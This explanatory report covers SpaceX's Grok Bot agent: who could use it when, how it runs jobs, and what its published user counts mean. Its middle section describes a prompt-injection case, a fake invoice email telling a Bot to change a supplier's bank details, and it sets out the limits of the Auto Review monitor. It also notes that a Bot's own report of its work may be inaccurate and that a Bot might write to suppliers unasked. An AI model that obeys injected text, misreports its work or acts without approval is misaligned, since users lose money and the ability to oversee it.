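# Grok Bot's first 400,000 users: SpaceX's AI agent and the evidence on its early growth

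## What Grok Bot is and who could use it in its first month

Grok Bot is an AI agent that SpaceX launched on 11 August 2026. It does office work and errands that take many steps, using the same apps and websites as the person it works for. In September the company said at an event in London that the product had drawn more than 400,000 users within a month. *وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «جروك بوت» يتجاوز 400 ألف مستخدم* (2026), a story from the Emirati news agency WAM published by Emarat Al Youm, reported about 418,000 weekly users by mid-September.

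Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing who could use Grok Bot. SpaceX expanded access several times between the launch and the London event, and some of the people who gained access paid nothing.

### An agent, a chatbot and two things called Grok

Suppose someone buys shoes online that don't fit, and the shop owes a refund. A chatbot will explain how returns usually work and write a polite email, but the customer still has to find the order number, log in to the shop, fill in the form and check two weeks later that the money came. An agent takes over those steps. It signs in to the shop's site on the customer's account, finds the order, submits the form, watches the inbox for a reply and writes again if none arrives. At some points it stops to ask the customer before going on. SpaceXAI advertises a similar job in *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026), which lists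 a "refunds manager" that finds a claim, files it and follows it through.

Chatbots and agents overlap in some ways. Many chatbots can search the web, and a Grok Bot user still types messages into a chat window. They differ more clearly in how long the work goes on and who keeps it going. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes the usual chat session as one that starts with setup, unfolds while the user looks on and ends when the conversation stops. The product's designers wanted an agent that outlasts the session, so Grok Bot works on a cloud computer, a machine in a data centre that keeps running after the user has shut the laptop.

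SpaceXAI's announcement *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) defines a Bot as "a worker you create inside Grok Bot for a specific job", such as sorting invoices or finding sales leads. One person can run many Bots, so the announcement's figure of millions created within a few weeks is not a count of users.

The name causes a second confusion. Grok is also the name of the chatbot that made xAI, the company's AI arm, well known, and of the family of models behind that chatbot. One of those models, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July, about a month before Grok Bot's public release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Grok Bot is a separate application and need not run on Grok models. At launch, Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* noted that the company did not appear to have disclosed which models it used. In October Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that Grok Bot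 would use Claude Opus 5.5 from the rival company Anthropic, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno, according to Constantin's *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (2026).

Anyone who confuses Grok Bot with the Grok chatbot will get the user numbers badly wrong. In June, Fortune (2026) put the chatbot's users at 117 million, nearly three hundred times the figure SpaceX gave in London for Grok Bot.

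### The company behind it

SpaceX, the rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk ran both and had founded xAI three years earlier. The deal reportedly valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, Amanda Gerut wrote in Fortune's technology newsletter. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June and raised roughly $75 billion, according to *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026).

The third piece was Cursor, a maker of AI software for programmers, which cost $60 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) attributes the deal to xAI having fallen behind in coding. xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to write code with Grok, but some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt it because rival tools worked better, and some xAI staff were using Claude instead. By July the two firms were releasing Grok 4.5 together, and Peers,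 in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary". According to SpaceXSI's (2026) post about its customer support desk, Cursor joined SpaceX's AI division on 14 August. Grok Bot had gone on sale three days earlier.

Grok Bot came out of a merger that had not quite closed, and Cursor has a large role in the product. Customers use a Cursor account, Cursor meters their usage, and Cursor published its own launch announcement. Constellation Research considered Grok Bot the first product of the merger. SpaceX's AI division has described it as an internal prototype that spread among its staff. In *Grok Bot*, a blog post that gathers early reactions, Tsai (2026) quotes an observer who was "80% sure" that Cursor's product team had built it and that the new name came later, but this is a guess. The commercial link is clear, and it matters for the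 user counts because it put Grok Bot in front of people who were already paying for Cursor.

The division has gone by three names in a year, which makes the documents confusing. It was xAI when SpaceX bought it. By July it was SpaceXAI, and it launched Grok Bot under that name. *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta* (Godwin, 2026) still used that name on 20 September. By 12 October the copyright line on the company's site read "SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC", or SpaceXSI for short, and *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription* (Moon, 2026) used the short form the next day. The support-desk post is dated September but uses the newest name, probably because someone updated it later.

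### Who had access, and when

Grok Bot had no subscription of its own. Access came with paid plans for two other products, the Grok chatbot and Cursor. The Grok plans, from lowest to highest, were SuperGrok Lite, SuperGrok, SuperGrok Plus and SuperGrok Heavy. Cursor had Pro, Pro+ and Ultra plans for individuals and Standard or Premium seats for teams, where a seat is one person's licence on a company's plan. For Grok Bot, Cursor's *Plans and billing* ranks SuperGrok level with Pro, SuperGrok Plus level with Pro+, and SuperGrok Heavy level with Ultra. SpaceX gave access to the top tier first, then worked down.

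| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra, Cursor Teams Premium | Part of the plan |
| By 19 August | People taking the free trial | Limited credit, 7-day window |
| 21 August | SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+, Cursor Teams Standard | Part of the plan |
| Between 22 August and 28 September | Plain SuperGrok, Cursor Pro | Part of the plan |
| 3 September | Grok and Cursor Enterprise customers, with any staff they invited | Free for two weeks |
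| 12 October | Premium, Super and Ultra tiers of The X Subscription | Part of the plan |

The first row of the table conflicts with the company's current launch page, where the list of plans has grown since launch. As first published, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) named only SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium, on desktop computers and iPhones, with a waiting list for large companies. Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot* lists the same three plans, and so does The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*. The press reports presumably drew on the company's announcement, so they don't confirm it independently, but they do show what the announcement contained on launch day. By 28 September, when Tsai copied from the page, the list included all three of the higher SuperGrok tiers, all three individual Cursor plans and both kinds of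 team seat. The page still had the date 11 August and the words "available today", so a reader would wrongly conclude that a Cursor Pro customer could have started on day one.

On 21 August SpaceXAI added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the remaining team seats, but not plain SuperGrok or Cursor Pro. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), part of a running log of changes to software companies' web pages, records the same list in the technical documentation that evening. An entry from the next morning, *Cursor Help* (2026), shows Cursor telling SuperGrok customers that they needed Plus or Heavy. Plain SuperGrok and Cursor Pro were on the edited launch page when Tsai copied it on 28 September. Their subscribers gained access at some point in those five weeks, so they had Grok Bot for at most about three weeks of its first month, and perhaps for none of it. If the cheaper plans have the most customers,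 as one would expect, then most of the people who ever qualified through a subscription did so after 21 August.

People without a qualifying plan could take a free trial. Tech Dev Notes logged Cursor explaining its terms on 19 August, two days before the wider opening. The trial ends when its credit runs out or after seven days, whichever comes first. Agent steps and tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) use up the credit, regardless of how many messages the user sends, so a single large job can exhaust it. This trial never turns into a paid plan, according to the terms Cursor gave later in the autumn, but Apple's introductory offer in the iPhone app does unless the customer cancels in time.

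Large companies got access on 3 September, when SpaceXAI gave existing Grok and Cursor Enterprise customers two weeks of free use and let them invite their whole organisation, "including people without an existing seat". The invitations may matter more than the free use, because a firm with 200 Cursor seats and 5,000 employees could offer Grok Bot to all 5,000 at no charge once an administrator had switched it on. The free period ran until about 17 September, so SpaceX almost certainly took its mid-September count during it.

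Just after the first month, SpaceX's AI division offered more free use during a three-day livestream of demonstrations, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot Galaxy*. On the last day, 17 September, it reset every existing user's usage allowance and offered a free month to new users who were active in the livestream's chat, according to Basenor's *SpaceXAI to Livestream Building a Company From Scratch With Grok Bot* (2026), a retailer's blog post that relies on a message on X. These offers came too late to explain 400,000 users in a month, but they may have raised any count from late September or October.

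The last row of the table covers the autumn, when SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) put Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid features of the social network X "all on one plan", although the Free and Plus tiers exclude Grok Bot. Existing subscribers could keep what they had. The new plan also changed how Grok Bot use was metered. On the edited launch page, the company had promised that Grok Bot came with its own allowance, so Grok and Cursor customers could try a Bot without using up any of their existing allowance. Under The X Subscription, all three draw on one weekly pool, so a Bot's work leaves less for Grok and Cursor.

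Grok Bot was in beta (released but still being tested) throughout its first month. It has since left beta, according to SpaceXSI's *Meet Grok Bot*.

### Weekly, daily and paid users

Companies count users in several ways, and one count can be several times larger than another. Weekly users are the people who use a product at least once in a given week, each counted once no matter how often they use it. Daily users are the people who use it on a given day. Paid users are the people on a paid plan, whether or not they have used it recently.

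A hypothetical company's agent has 100 customers. Fifty pay, and fifty have a free trial or a free invitation from their employer. In one week, 60 customers give the agent something to do, of whom 35 pay and 25 don't. Twenty of those 60 use it on Tuesday. The company could accurately report 60 weekly users, 20 daily users or 50 paid users for that same week. It could also report 35 if it counts only paying customers who used the agent that week, or 100 if it counts everyone who has ever signed up.

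The gap can be far wider in practice. According to Fortune's figures, only 1.9 million (1.6%) of the 117 million people who used the Grok chatbot in June paid for it.

Grok Bot's trial and payment arrangements complicate its user counts. A seven-day trial that starts on a Thursday runs into the following week, so one person can appear in two weekly totals and then never come back. It is also unclear who counts as a paid user. A programmer who bought Cursor Ultra in the spring to write code, and gave a Bot one job in August, is a user on a paid plan but never chose to pay for Grok Bot. An office worker whose employer invited the whole staff during the free fortnight may use it every day and pay nothing. Whether that worker counts as "paid" depends on whether SpaceX looks at the individual or at the employer's contract.

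Use is harder to define for an agent than for a chatbot. A person has to open a chatbot to use it, but a Bot can repeat a saved job on a schedule. If a Bot files expense receipts every Monday while its owner is on holiday, the owner counts as a user if the company counts accounts with any activity, but not if it counts people who open the app.

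## How Grok Bot carries out a job, according to its maker's documents

SpaceX's AI division and Cursor, which make and sell Grok Bot, have published the fullest accounts of how it works, in manuals, security documentation and launch announcements. These documents are good evidence of what the designers intended but weak evidence of reliability, because a manual can list every step of a job without showing how often a Bot completes them without a mistake. The product has also changed quickly. Most of the dated manual pages are from November 2026, so the people SpaceX counted in mid-September used an earlier version, which may have lacked some of the features and limits in the current manuals.

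### Filing an invoice

Suppose the owner of a small firm gets about thirty supplier invoices a month by email. She wants each one saved in Google Drive, listed in a Google spreadsheet and entered on a bookkeeping website that Grok Bot has no plugin for. SpaceXAI advertised a similar job at launch, in which an "ops Bot" in its own offices was processing invoices that arrived in Gmail.

She creates a Bot and sends it a message about the job. SpaceXSI's *Message and collaborate* advises leading with the result, "not a detailed imitation of every click", and stating what the Bot may change and where it must stop. So she tells it to save, list and enter every new invoice, but not to pay anyone or write to a supplier.

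Very little of the work happens on her laptop. According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security*, the app sends her message to Cursor's servers, and Cursor selects an AI model and sends it the prompt. When the model calls for an action, such as searching the inbox, a plugin or her cloud computer carries it out. The result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. This repeats until the job is done or needs her input.

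Gmail, Drive and Sheets have plugins, which the manuals also call apps or connectors. To connect one, she logs in to Google in her own browser and authorises Grok Bot. Google then issues a token, which lets software access her account without the password. Cursor's servers hold the token, so the model receives the results of an inbox search but never the token.

The bookkeeping website requires an ordinary login. According to SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps*, the Bot first looks for the login in Vault, Grok Bot's store for passwords and payment cards. If it isn't there, the Bot tries a connected password manager such as 1Password. If that fails too, it sends her a form to fill in. The software enters the password on the page without showing it to the model. Some sites require a passkey, a puzzle to prove that the visitor is human, or an approval on another device. The Bot then gives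 her control of its computer, she completes that step, and the Bot continues.

In chats in the Grok Bot app, the model can see the number and security code of a saved payment card, and it can pay at checkout without getting approval each time. SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* advises anyone who wants to approve every payment not to save a card.

Once signed in, the Bot acts as the owner. It has no identity of its own, so it can do exactly what her account can do on the bookkeeping site.

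The Bot is supposed to use a plugin where one exists, and a browser only for services without one or for visual work that the plugin doesn't cover. A plugin accepts a structured command, such as a request to edit a particular cell, while a Bot in a browser has to find the right box on the page and click on it. Bots can use platforms with no software connection, which was a selling point at launch, but SpaceXSI describes plugins as more reliable. Some websites block browser traffic from data centres, and the owner may have to sign in herself or route the Bot's traffic through her desktop. Plugins also have limitations. For example, the Gmail plugin connects one mailbox at a time, which is awkward for a firm that gets invoices at two addresses.

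The browser and files are on the cloud computer, so she doesn't have to be present, but she can watch. SpaceXAI's designers tried four layouts for showing the Bot's screen and found that more prominent displays encouraged people to supervise more. They wanted users to watch less, so they chose a small icon that turns purple while the computer is active, with a side preview and a full-screen view for anyone who wants more. The approvals are more important as a result, because users see less of the work as it happens.

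### Where a Bot stops to ask

Before a Bot runs a command, uses a plugin or operates the browser, a separate AI model called Auto Review checks the action. Most actions go ahead without asking the user. When one needs permission, a card in the chat shows the proposed action and its details, and the user can allow it once, always allow it or deny it. "Always allow" saves a rule that lets similar actions go ahead in future. The user can also write rules in plain words, such as "ask first before submitting anything on the bookkeeping site". If two rules conflict, the one that requires asking applies.

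Auto Review is meant to count only the owner's messages as instructions. This matters for invoices, because a fraudster can send an email that looks like a bill and contains an order to change a supplier's bank details. The Bot should treat that text as information. People would have to try to trick the Bot to find out whether it does this reliably, because a manual can only describe how it should behave.

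SpaceXSI acknowledges the limits of Auto Review. If a user switches it off, the Bot acts without checks and ignores the user's rules. Approval covers only the proposed action and doesn't reverse anything already done. Because the reviewer is itself a model, the company advises users to limit what a Bot can access. SpaceXSI said in September that its own support desk had started far more cautiously than the default settings, with a person approving every write action.

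If the owner started the work with a message, the approval card stays open until she answers. If a schedule or an incoming email started it, the card expires after 30 minutes and the Bot doesn't take the action. For example, if an invoice arrives at 2 a.m. and the Bot needs permission to enter it on the bookkeeping site, the request expires at about 2:30 and the invoice isn't entered until she asks the Bot to try again. SpaceXAI promised on its launch page that its agents "keep working 24/7", but while the owner is asleep they can finish only work that needs no approval or that she has approved in advance.

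The Bot reports back with a message in the same chat, next to a record of the tools it used and the files it made. In a mock-up by SpaceXAI's designers, an expenses Bot writes, "14 receipts in. Still missing your Uber from Tuesday." The message is the Bot's own account of its work and could be wrong. SpaceXAI recommends also asking for evidence: links, screenshots or a short log of actions.

### Routines and memory

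So far the owner has had one batch of invoices filed. To make the job repeat, she needs what Grok Bot's makers call a routine, which assigns work to one Bot and sets when it runs. A skill describes how to do the work.

At launch, SpaceXAI said users could teach the Bot a job by asking it to follow along the next time they did the work, correcting it, and then letting it run on its own. The current version is narrower. The company's *Frequently asked questions* describes a feature, not yet available to everyone, that records a single browser task for up to ten minutes. The Bot turns the recording into a draft skill for the user to review and test. The designers' account treats skills as saved prompts, so "learning" most likely means that the Bot gains written instructions, not that anyone retrains the model.

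A salesperson quoted on the launch page said they had shown Grok Bot a workflow once and would "just fully trust it to run forever". But the FAQ recommends trying a skill on a real one-time task before making it a routine. That seems wise for a routine that handles thirty invoices a month, since an error in the saved steps would repeat with every invoice.

A routine can run on a schedule, for example to check Gmail every weekday at eight. It can also start when mail arrives at an address that belongs to the user's Bots. The user can claim one such address and add a label to it for invoices, but anyone can write to a labelled address, so SpaceXSI advises limiting the routine to known senders. The routine can't filter by subject, so a newsletter from a supplier would start it just as an invoice would, and the Bot would have to tell them apart.

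Bots also keep notes between jobs. SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots* lists what they save, including the user's preferences, standing rules, personal facts and a dated log of past work. The invoice Bot might note that one supplier always bills in euros. A Bot decides what to save without asking first, and it doesn't always mention that it has saved something. No screen displays a personal Bot's memory, so the owner has to ask the Bot what it remembers and tell it to correct or forget things.

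Memory is a poor place to keep a safety rule. If a user tells Grok Bot never to pay anyone, it stores the instruction as a note, and Auto Review doesn't check changes to notes. SpaceXSI recommends backing up such limits with approval rules and reopening the original source before any important decision.

### Several Bots and one to manage them

A firm might have one Bot for invoices and another for purchasing. When the invoice Bot finds a bill that doesn't match the order, it can message the purchasing Bot, which wakes, deals with the request and can reply later. The owner can see the exchange. She can also put two to six Bots in a group chat, where they divide up the work. Each reply uses some of her allowance, and no setting stops Bots from messaging each other, so she has to tell them not to.

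SpaceXSI's manuals differ on whether Grok Bot can request approvals in group chats. The messaging page, last updated on 12 November, rules out such requests, while the approvals page, from 23 November, explains who may answer them. The product may have changed between those dates, or one of the pages may be wrong.

Users with more Bots have more to check on. According to SpaceXAI's design article, early users handled this by creating a "chief of staff" Bot to direct the specialists. The designers had considered dashboards and assignment boards but decided that these gave people more to coordinate. The chief of staff has since become a standard feature called the primary Bot, which coordinates the others and checks in with the user unprompted. The owner can ask it for the morning's news and get one answer covering every Bot, as SpaceXAI's product overview shows. Her purchasing question would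 reach her in that summary, relayed by the primary Bot.

SpaceX's AI division doesn't always organise its own Bots this way. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five Bots that handle customer accounts, billing and payments. Their organisation chart has no chief of staff, and each Bot reports to a named person or a team lead.

### One computer per user

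The makers' descriptions conflict on whether Bots share a cloud computer or each have their own. On 11 August SpaceXAI wrote that Bots "share a computer of their own in the cloud". On 3 September SpaceXAI's enterprise announcement and a design article both described each Bot as having its own computer, but the enterprise announcement also described the isolation as being between users. Constellation Research reported at launch that Grok Bot "has its own virtual machine", which fits either version.

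According to Cursor's current *Grok Bot security FAQ*, each user gets one dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger one), which all of that user's Bots share. The manuals from SpaceX's AI division describe the same arrangement. The launch page already described a shared computer, so the September sentences were probably loose wording and not evidence of a different design that lasted a few weeks. Each Bot does have its own screen on the shared machine, which may have caused the confusion.

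| | Among one person's Bots | Between different people |
|---|---|---|
| Files, browser logins, command-line credentials | Shared | Separate |
| Plugins and skills | Shared | Separate, except what the owner of a shared Bot adds to it |
| Screen | One per Bot | Separate |
| Memory | One per Bot, plus a few common facts such as name and time zone | Separate, except what a shared Bot learns for its team |
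| Routines | Each belongs to one Bot | Separate |

A user's Bots have separate names, chats and memories, but they share a computer and its logins. If the owner signs in to the company's bank for a payroll Bot, the invoice Bot can use the same open session. SpaceXSI warns users, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." Deleting the payroll Bot leaves its files and logins on the computer. When a job needs its own computer and passwords, Cursor advises giving it a separate Cursor user. A reported leak of private data has been linked to a shared computer.

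The barrier between users is much stronger. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* says each machine has its own kernel (the core of the operating system), memory and virtual devices, which is meant to keep one customer's Bots from reaching another customer's computer. Confirming that this works would take outside testing.

### What changed after the first month

The Bots described so far each belong to one person, but on 28 September SpaceX's AI division added Team Bots, which a whole team can use. The owner gives a Team Bot files, instructions, plugins and credentials, and colleagues talk to it in their own chats or in Slack, a workplace messaging service. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) says that each person's conversations stay private and that the Bot keeps separate memories for each person. The Bot can also learn things for the whole team, but the owner or a manager has to approve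 what it learns from colleagues.

An expert has to teach a shared Bot only once. *Giving every team a data scientist with Grok Bot* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of Data Bot, which the company's data scientists maintain and other staff use to ask questions about company data. A correction to Data Bot reaches everyone who uses it, whereas a personal Bot depends on what its owner knows how to teach it.

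Team Bots don't always follow the rule of one computer per user. In a colleague's private chat, the Team Bot usually works on that colleague's computer and asks before using their accounts. In a Slack channel or group chat, it has its own computer. Any secret the owner adds is available in every teammate's chat, so the owner has to trust the whole team with it. Cursor notes that shared Bots run without Auto Review in chats where nobody can answer an approval request, unless a company on the Enterprise plan has turned on the setting that makes it compulsory, which is off by default.

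Team Bots launched too late to affect the mid-September user count. They could affect later counts if SpaceX includes people who ask a colleague's Bot a question in Slack.

Following Musk's October announcement about Claude Opus 5.5 and other outside models, the FAQ now says that Grok Bot chooses a model for each task, from either SpaceX's AI division or an approved outside provider. Users can't choose the model or see which one Grok Bot used. A company's list of permitted models in Cursor doesn't apply to Grok Bot, so a Bot may still send the company's data to a provider that the company has excluded in Cursor.

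This makes reports about Grok Bot's quality harder to compare. Someone who tested it in August and again in November may have used different models through the same interface, and a user whose invoice Bot starts making mistakes can't check whether the model changed. It isn't clear whether Grok Bot was already using outside models in its first month.

Version 1.0 followed on 2 November. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) describes Bots that are faster, more reliable in the browser and more efficient, and that can join video calls. Its summary line says they also "take on work without being asked", but the details further down say only that Bots can recognise work that needs doing and "offer to take it on". The August launch page had already made a similar claim, describing Bots "picking up work before you need to ask" as they got to know their users.

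A Bot that notices an overdue invoice and offers to chase the supplier saves the owner of the small firm some attention, but one that writes to the supplier unasked could damage a relationship or reopen a dispute she had settled by phone. According to the November manuals, Bots mostly wait for her approval before sending such messages. If a Bot writes an email she didn't ask for, to be sent from its own address, the email stays a draft until she presses Send. Mail from her connected Gmail account also starts as a draft, but she can turn that protection off for a particular Bot. Auto Review then becomes the main check before a message goes out in her name.

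## The user counts SpaceX has given, from London to October

SpaceX gave a count of Grok Bot's "weekly users" at an event in London in September and a count of its "paid weekly users" on a call with investors on 20 October. The October number is almost twice the September one, but any estimate of growth between them depends partly on what each term covers.

### The London figure

The most detailed account of the London presentation is the WAM story that Emarat Al Youm ran on 23 September. SpaceX told its audience that Grok Bot had about 418,000 weekly users by the middle of the month, 14% more than the week before. WAM did not name the event or the speaker, or define a user. Shorouk News' *وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي جروك بوت من سبيس إكس* (2026) reported the 400,000 figure in Egypt on the same day.

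WAM filed its story from Washington, although the event was in London. Its reporter probably worked from somebody else's account, most likely in English, but no English original has been found. The original matters because the Arabic text has only the ordinary word for "users", and a translator could easily have left out the word "active" or "paid" if it was on the slide.

The claim of "more than 400,000 users within a month" is probably the same count, rounded down. If "mid-September" means the 15th, and the count was rising by 14% a week, it passed 400,000 on about the 12th or 13th. That is only a day or two after the one-month mark of 11 September, which is close enough for a headline. The claim could also mean that 400,000 people had tried Grok Bot at least once by 11 September, which would be a less demanding measure.

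The timing is slightly odd, because if the event took place shortly before the press reports, SpaceX could have had numbers for the week that ended on 20 September, which included the end of the free period for large companies. SpaceX may have finished its slides before those numbers were available.

### What 14% a week means

Dividing 418,000 by 1.14 gives about 367,000 users for the previous week, so Grok Bot had a net gain of roughly 51,000 users in seven days. If 20,000 of the previous week's users didn't come back, for example, 71,000 other people must have started or returned.

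A count that grows by 14% a week doubles in about 5.3 weeks (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1.14). SpaceX presumably rounded the percentage, so the actual rate could be anywhere from 13.5% to 14.5%, and the doubling time between 5.1 and 5.5 weeks. No product grows that fast for long. A year at 14% a week would take Grok Bot from 418,000 weekly users to about 380 million.

Growth also slowed in the fifth week, so the 14% rise was not a sign that demand was speeding up. Grok Bot had no public users until 11 August. If it had 367,000 four weeks later, it had gained an average of about 92,000 a week, compared with only 51,000 in the fifth week. Some slowing is normal after a launch, because the keenest subscribers try a new product in the first few days. SpaceX had also opened access in steps, each of which would have brought a burst of new people.

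### 800,000 in early October

*Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the second count, which SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, gave analysts on the October call. She said Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, double the number in September.

The table shows what the user count would have been had it grown at the London rate from 15 September. The last column shows the steady weekly growth that would have brought the count to 800,000 by each date.

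| Date | Weekly users if growth stayed at 14% | Weekly growth needed to reach 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 418,000 | |
| 22 September | 477,000 | 91% |
| 29 September | 543,000 | 38% |
| 6 October | 619,000 | 24% |
| 13 October | 706,000 | 18% |
| 20 October | 805,000 | 14% |

At the London rate, Grok Bot would have reached 800,000 users at about the time of the call, roughly two weeks after the date Shotwell gave. So either growth sped up after mid-September or the two counts measure different things.

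Even if the London count included people who paid nothing and Shotwell's left them out, that difference wouldn't explain the increase. Every paid weekly user is also a weekly user, so the early October total was at least 800,000, and higher if anyone was on a free trial. The total therefore rose by at least 91% from mid-September, and the number of paid users rose by more. If a quarter of the London users paid nothing, for example, paid users went from about 314,000 to 800,000, which is growth of 37% a week over three weeks or 26% over four.

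Growth sped up unless SpaceX counted users more loosely in October than in London. For example, the October count might include subscribers whose scheduled Bots ran without them, while the London count may have left them out. Or "paid weekly users" might cover every employee on a company's contract, including some who never opened the app. Neither Osmonbekov nor the other press report of the figure gives a definition, so both explanations are possible, but no evidence supports either.

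Rounding could also account for part of the gap. If Shotwell rounded up from 760,000, and "earlier that month" meant as late as the 13th, then growth of about 16% a week would have been enough, which is barely above the London rate. Growth seems to have held up after mid-September and probably quickened, though by how much is uncertain.

Growth might have sped up by October. If SpaceX waited until late September to open access to plain SuperGrok and Cursor Pro, a large group of subscribers gained access just after the London count. GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is here for more subscribers* (2026) reported on 22 August that access had widened to SuperGrok Plus and Cursor Pro+, but that was too early to explain an October surge. The free month that SpaceX's AI division offered viewers of its livestream came at the right time, although it is unclear whether someone on a free month of a paid plan counts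 as a "paid" user. Outside estimates of daily users also climbed steeply in the autumn, according to Eastmoney's *Grok Bot用户连续16天增长！马斯克强调增长速度前所未见* (2026).

Shotwell's comparison with September gives a rough check on how many of the 418,000 users in SpaceX's London figure were paying. If the paid count for that week was 400,000, half of the later 800,000, then only 18,000 users, about 4%, were using Grok Bot free. In iFeng's *连续16天增长创纪录* (2026), the number had more than doubled from the month before, so the free share could have been higher. If the paid count had grown 2.2 times, for example, the September base was about 364,000, and about 54,000 of the 418,000 users, or 13%, weren't paying.

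This check works only if Shotwell was comparing 800,000 with a September count of paid users. She may instead have compared it with the London figure, since 1.9 times is close enough to double for a remark on a call. In that case, her comparison is not evidence of how many people paid in September.

On the same call Musk said that Grok Bot was "seeing the fastest growth of a product that I've ever seen in my life". As Osmonbekov reports the remark, Musk did not say how he measured growth, and the comparison depends heavily on the measure. SpaceX's other Grok products gained about 28 million monthly users in the first three months of 2026, or more than 2 million a week. Grok Bot's weekly users grew by perhaps 100,000 to 130,000 a week between the London count and early October. Percentage growth supports Musk's claim better, because the other products' monthly users rose only 31% in that quarter,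 while Grok Bot's weekly users nearly doubled in a month or less. But a small, new product can double far more easily than one with 89 million users.

Musk also told analysts that people were using Grok Bot "more per week". If so, the work done by Bots was growing faster than the user counts, but he gave no figure for that in Osmonbekov's account. Shotwell said that businesses were the fastest-growing category of users and that they used it for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. That fits with a product that many people get through an employer, and it makes the rule for counting employees more important.

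The 800,000 figure was still current when Osmonbekov wrote on 3 November. It is now about two months old, a long time for a product growing this quickly.

### Whether free users were in the London count

Mid-September was a poor time to count users, because large companies were in their two free weeks and everyone else could use the free trial. WAM doesn't describe the 418,000 as paid users, so the simplest reading is that SpaceX counted everyone who used the product, including those who paid nothing.

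Nobody outside the company knows how many such people there were, but even a small number per firm could have affected the count. In its enterprise announcement of 3 September, SpaceXAI said that "thousands of organizations" had adopted Grok Bot since launch, and named the legal software company Legora, the server maker Supermicro and ServiceTitan, which sells software to tradespeople. If 2,000 organisations, the fewest that "thousands" allows, had each added 26 people in the week before the London count, they would account for the whole gain of 51,000. Most of those organisations may not have been Enterprise customers, and so may not have been eligible for the offer, but a few large employers could have had the same effect.

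The free period probably distorted the total user count more than the growth rate. It began on 3 September, so both of the weeks used to calculate the 14% growth fell almost entirely within it, and the terms were similar in each. The comparison can't show how many invited employees would stay once their employer had to pay.

The October count is more useful for that question, because the free fortnight had ended about two weeks earlier. If free users had made up much of the London total and then left, Grok Bot would have had to replace them all and also add several hundred thousand paying users. It seems more likely that there were few free users, or that many of their employers went on to pay. If many employers did pay, the paid count could have jumped in late September without any new users. An employee who used a Bot free on the 16th and under a company contract on the 23rd was a weekly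 user in both weeks but a paid user only in the second.

Musk has said that Grok Bot has no free tier and that everyone except trial users has to pay. This comes from a post by the Chinese technology site IT Home, carried by iFeng, that summarised an article from the investing site Tikr. The post gives no date for Musk's statement beyond "previously".

The statement may well be right for October. It is true for mid-September only if Musk counts the two-week enterprise period as a trial, because employees without a licence could use Grok Bot then without they or their employers paying for it. Even in October, "pay" meant paying for a plan that included Grok Bot, rather than for Grok Bot itself.

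Still, a paywall makes a count harder to inflate, because people can use a free product for a week just out of curiosity. *Top analyst*, a June article about the Grok chatbot (Osmonbekov, 2026), cites Vineet Kumar, a Purdue University professor who studies this kind of pricing. He said that a more generous free offer brings in more people, but if it is too generous they have less reason to upgrade. SpaceX gave companies a short free period and everyone else a small trial, so most of those 800,000 people, or their employers, must have been paying for something.

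SpaceX appears to have published one claim in the enterprise announcement before anyone had finished checking it. The announcement refers to examples from "the [millions] of bots created in the past few weeks", with the square brackets on the published page. Writers often use brackets like these to mark a figure that still has to be confirmed. The claim could still be true. Two million Bots would be between five and six for each of the 367,000 people who used Grok Bot about a week later, and SpaceX tells customers in the same announcement that they will usually manage several.

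### How the counts compare with Grok's

In the filing for its June share sale, SpaceX reported about 117 million monthly users of "Grok AI features" on 31 March, up from about 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). The number that Fortune published in June was therefore already two and a half months old. "AI features" presumably includes the Grok buttons inside the social network X as well as the chatbot's own app, so many of the 117 million may only have tapped one of those buttons under a post.

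Comparing the 117 million with the London figure exaggerates the gap between the two products. A monthly count includes people who use a product only once that month, and a count for any given week would miss most of them. Also, nearly all of Grok's users pay nothing.

The number of subscribers is a better comparison. Osmonbekov's June article and Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX* both give a total of 1.9 million paid subscribers to SuperGrok, SuperGrok Heavy and SuperGrok Lite. Both took it from the filing, so they don't confirm each other. Grok Bot's 800,000 paid weekly users equal 42% of that total, and the 418,000 given in London equal 22%.

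The October user count may include Cursor customers, which is the main reason it doesn't show that two in five Grok subscribers had taken up the new agent. SpaceX completed its acquisition of Cursor months after the filing's March count (Cursor, 2026), so the 1.9 million excludes Cursor's customers, who could use Grok Bot from the day it launched. If half of the users SpaceX reported in London came through Cursor, only 209,000 came through Grok, and the share of Grok subscribers using the agent falls from 22% to 11%. We can only guess at the actual split unless SpaceX publishes it.

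The 1.9 million also includes subscribers to SuperGrok Lite, which didn't come with Grok Bot, so fewer Grok subscribers could use it. But some of Grok Bot's users must have bought a Grok plan after March, perhaps to get a Bot, and the 1.9 million doesn't include them. Invited employees may have had neither kind of subscription.

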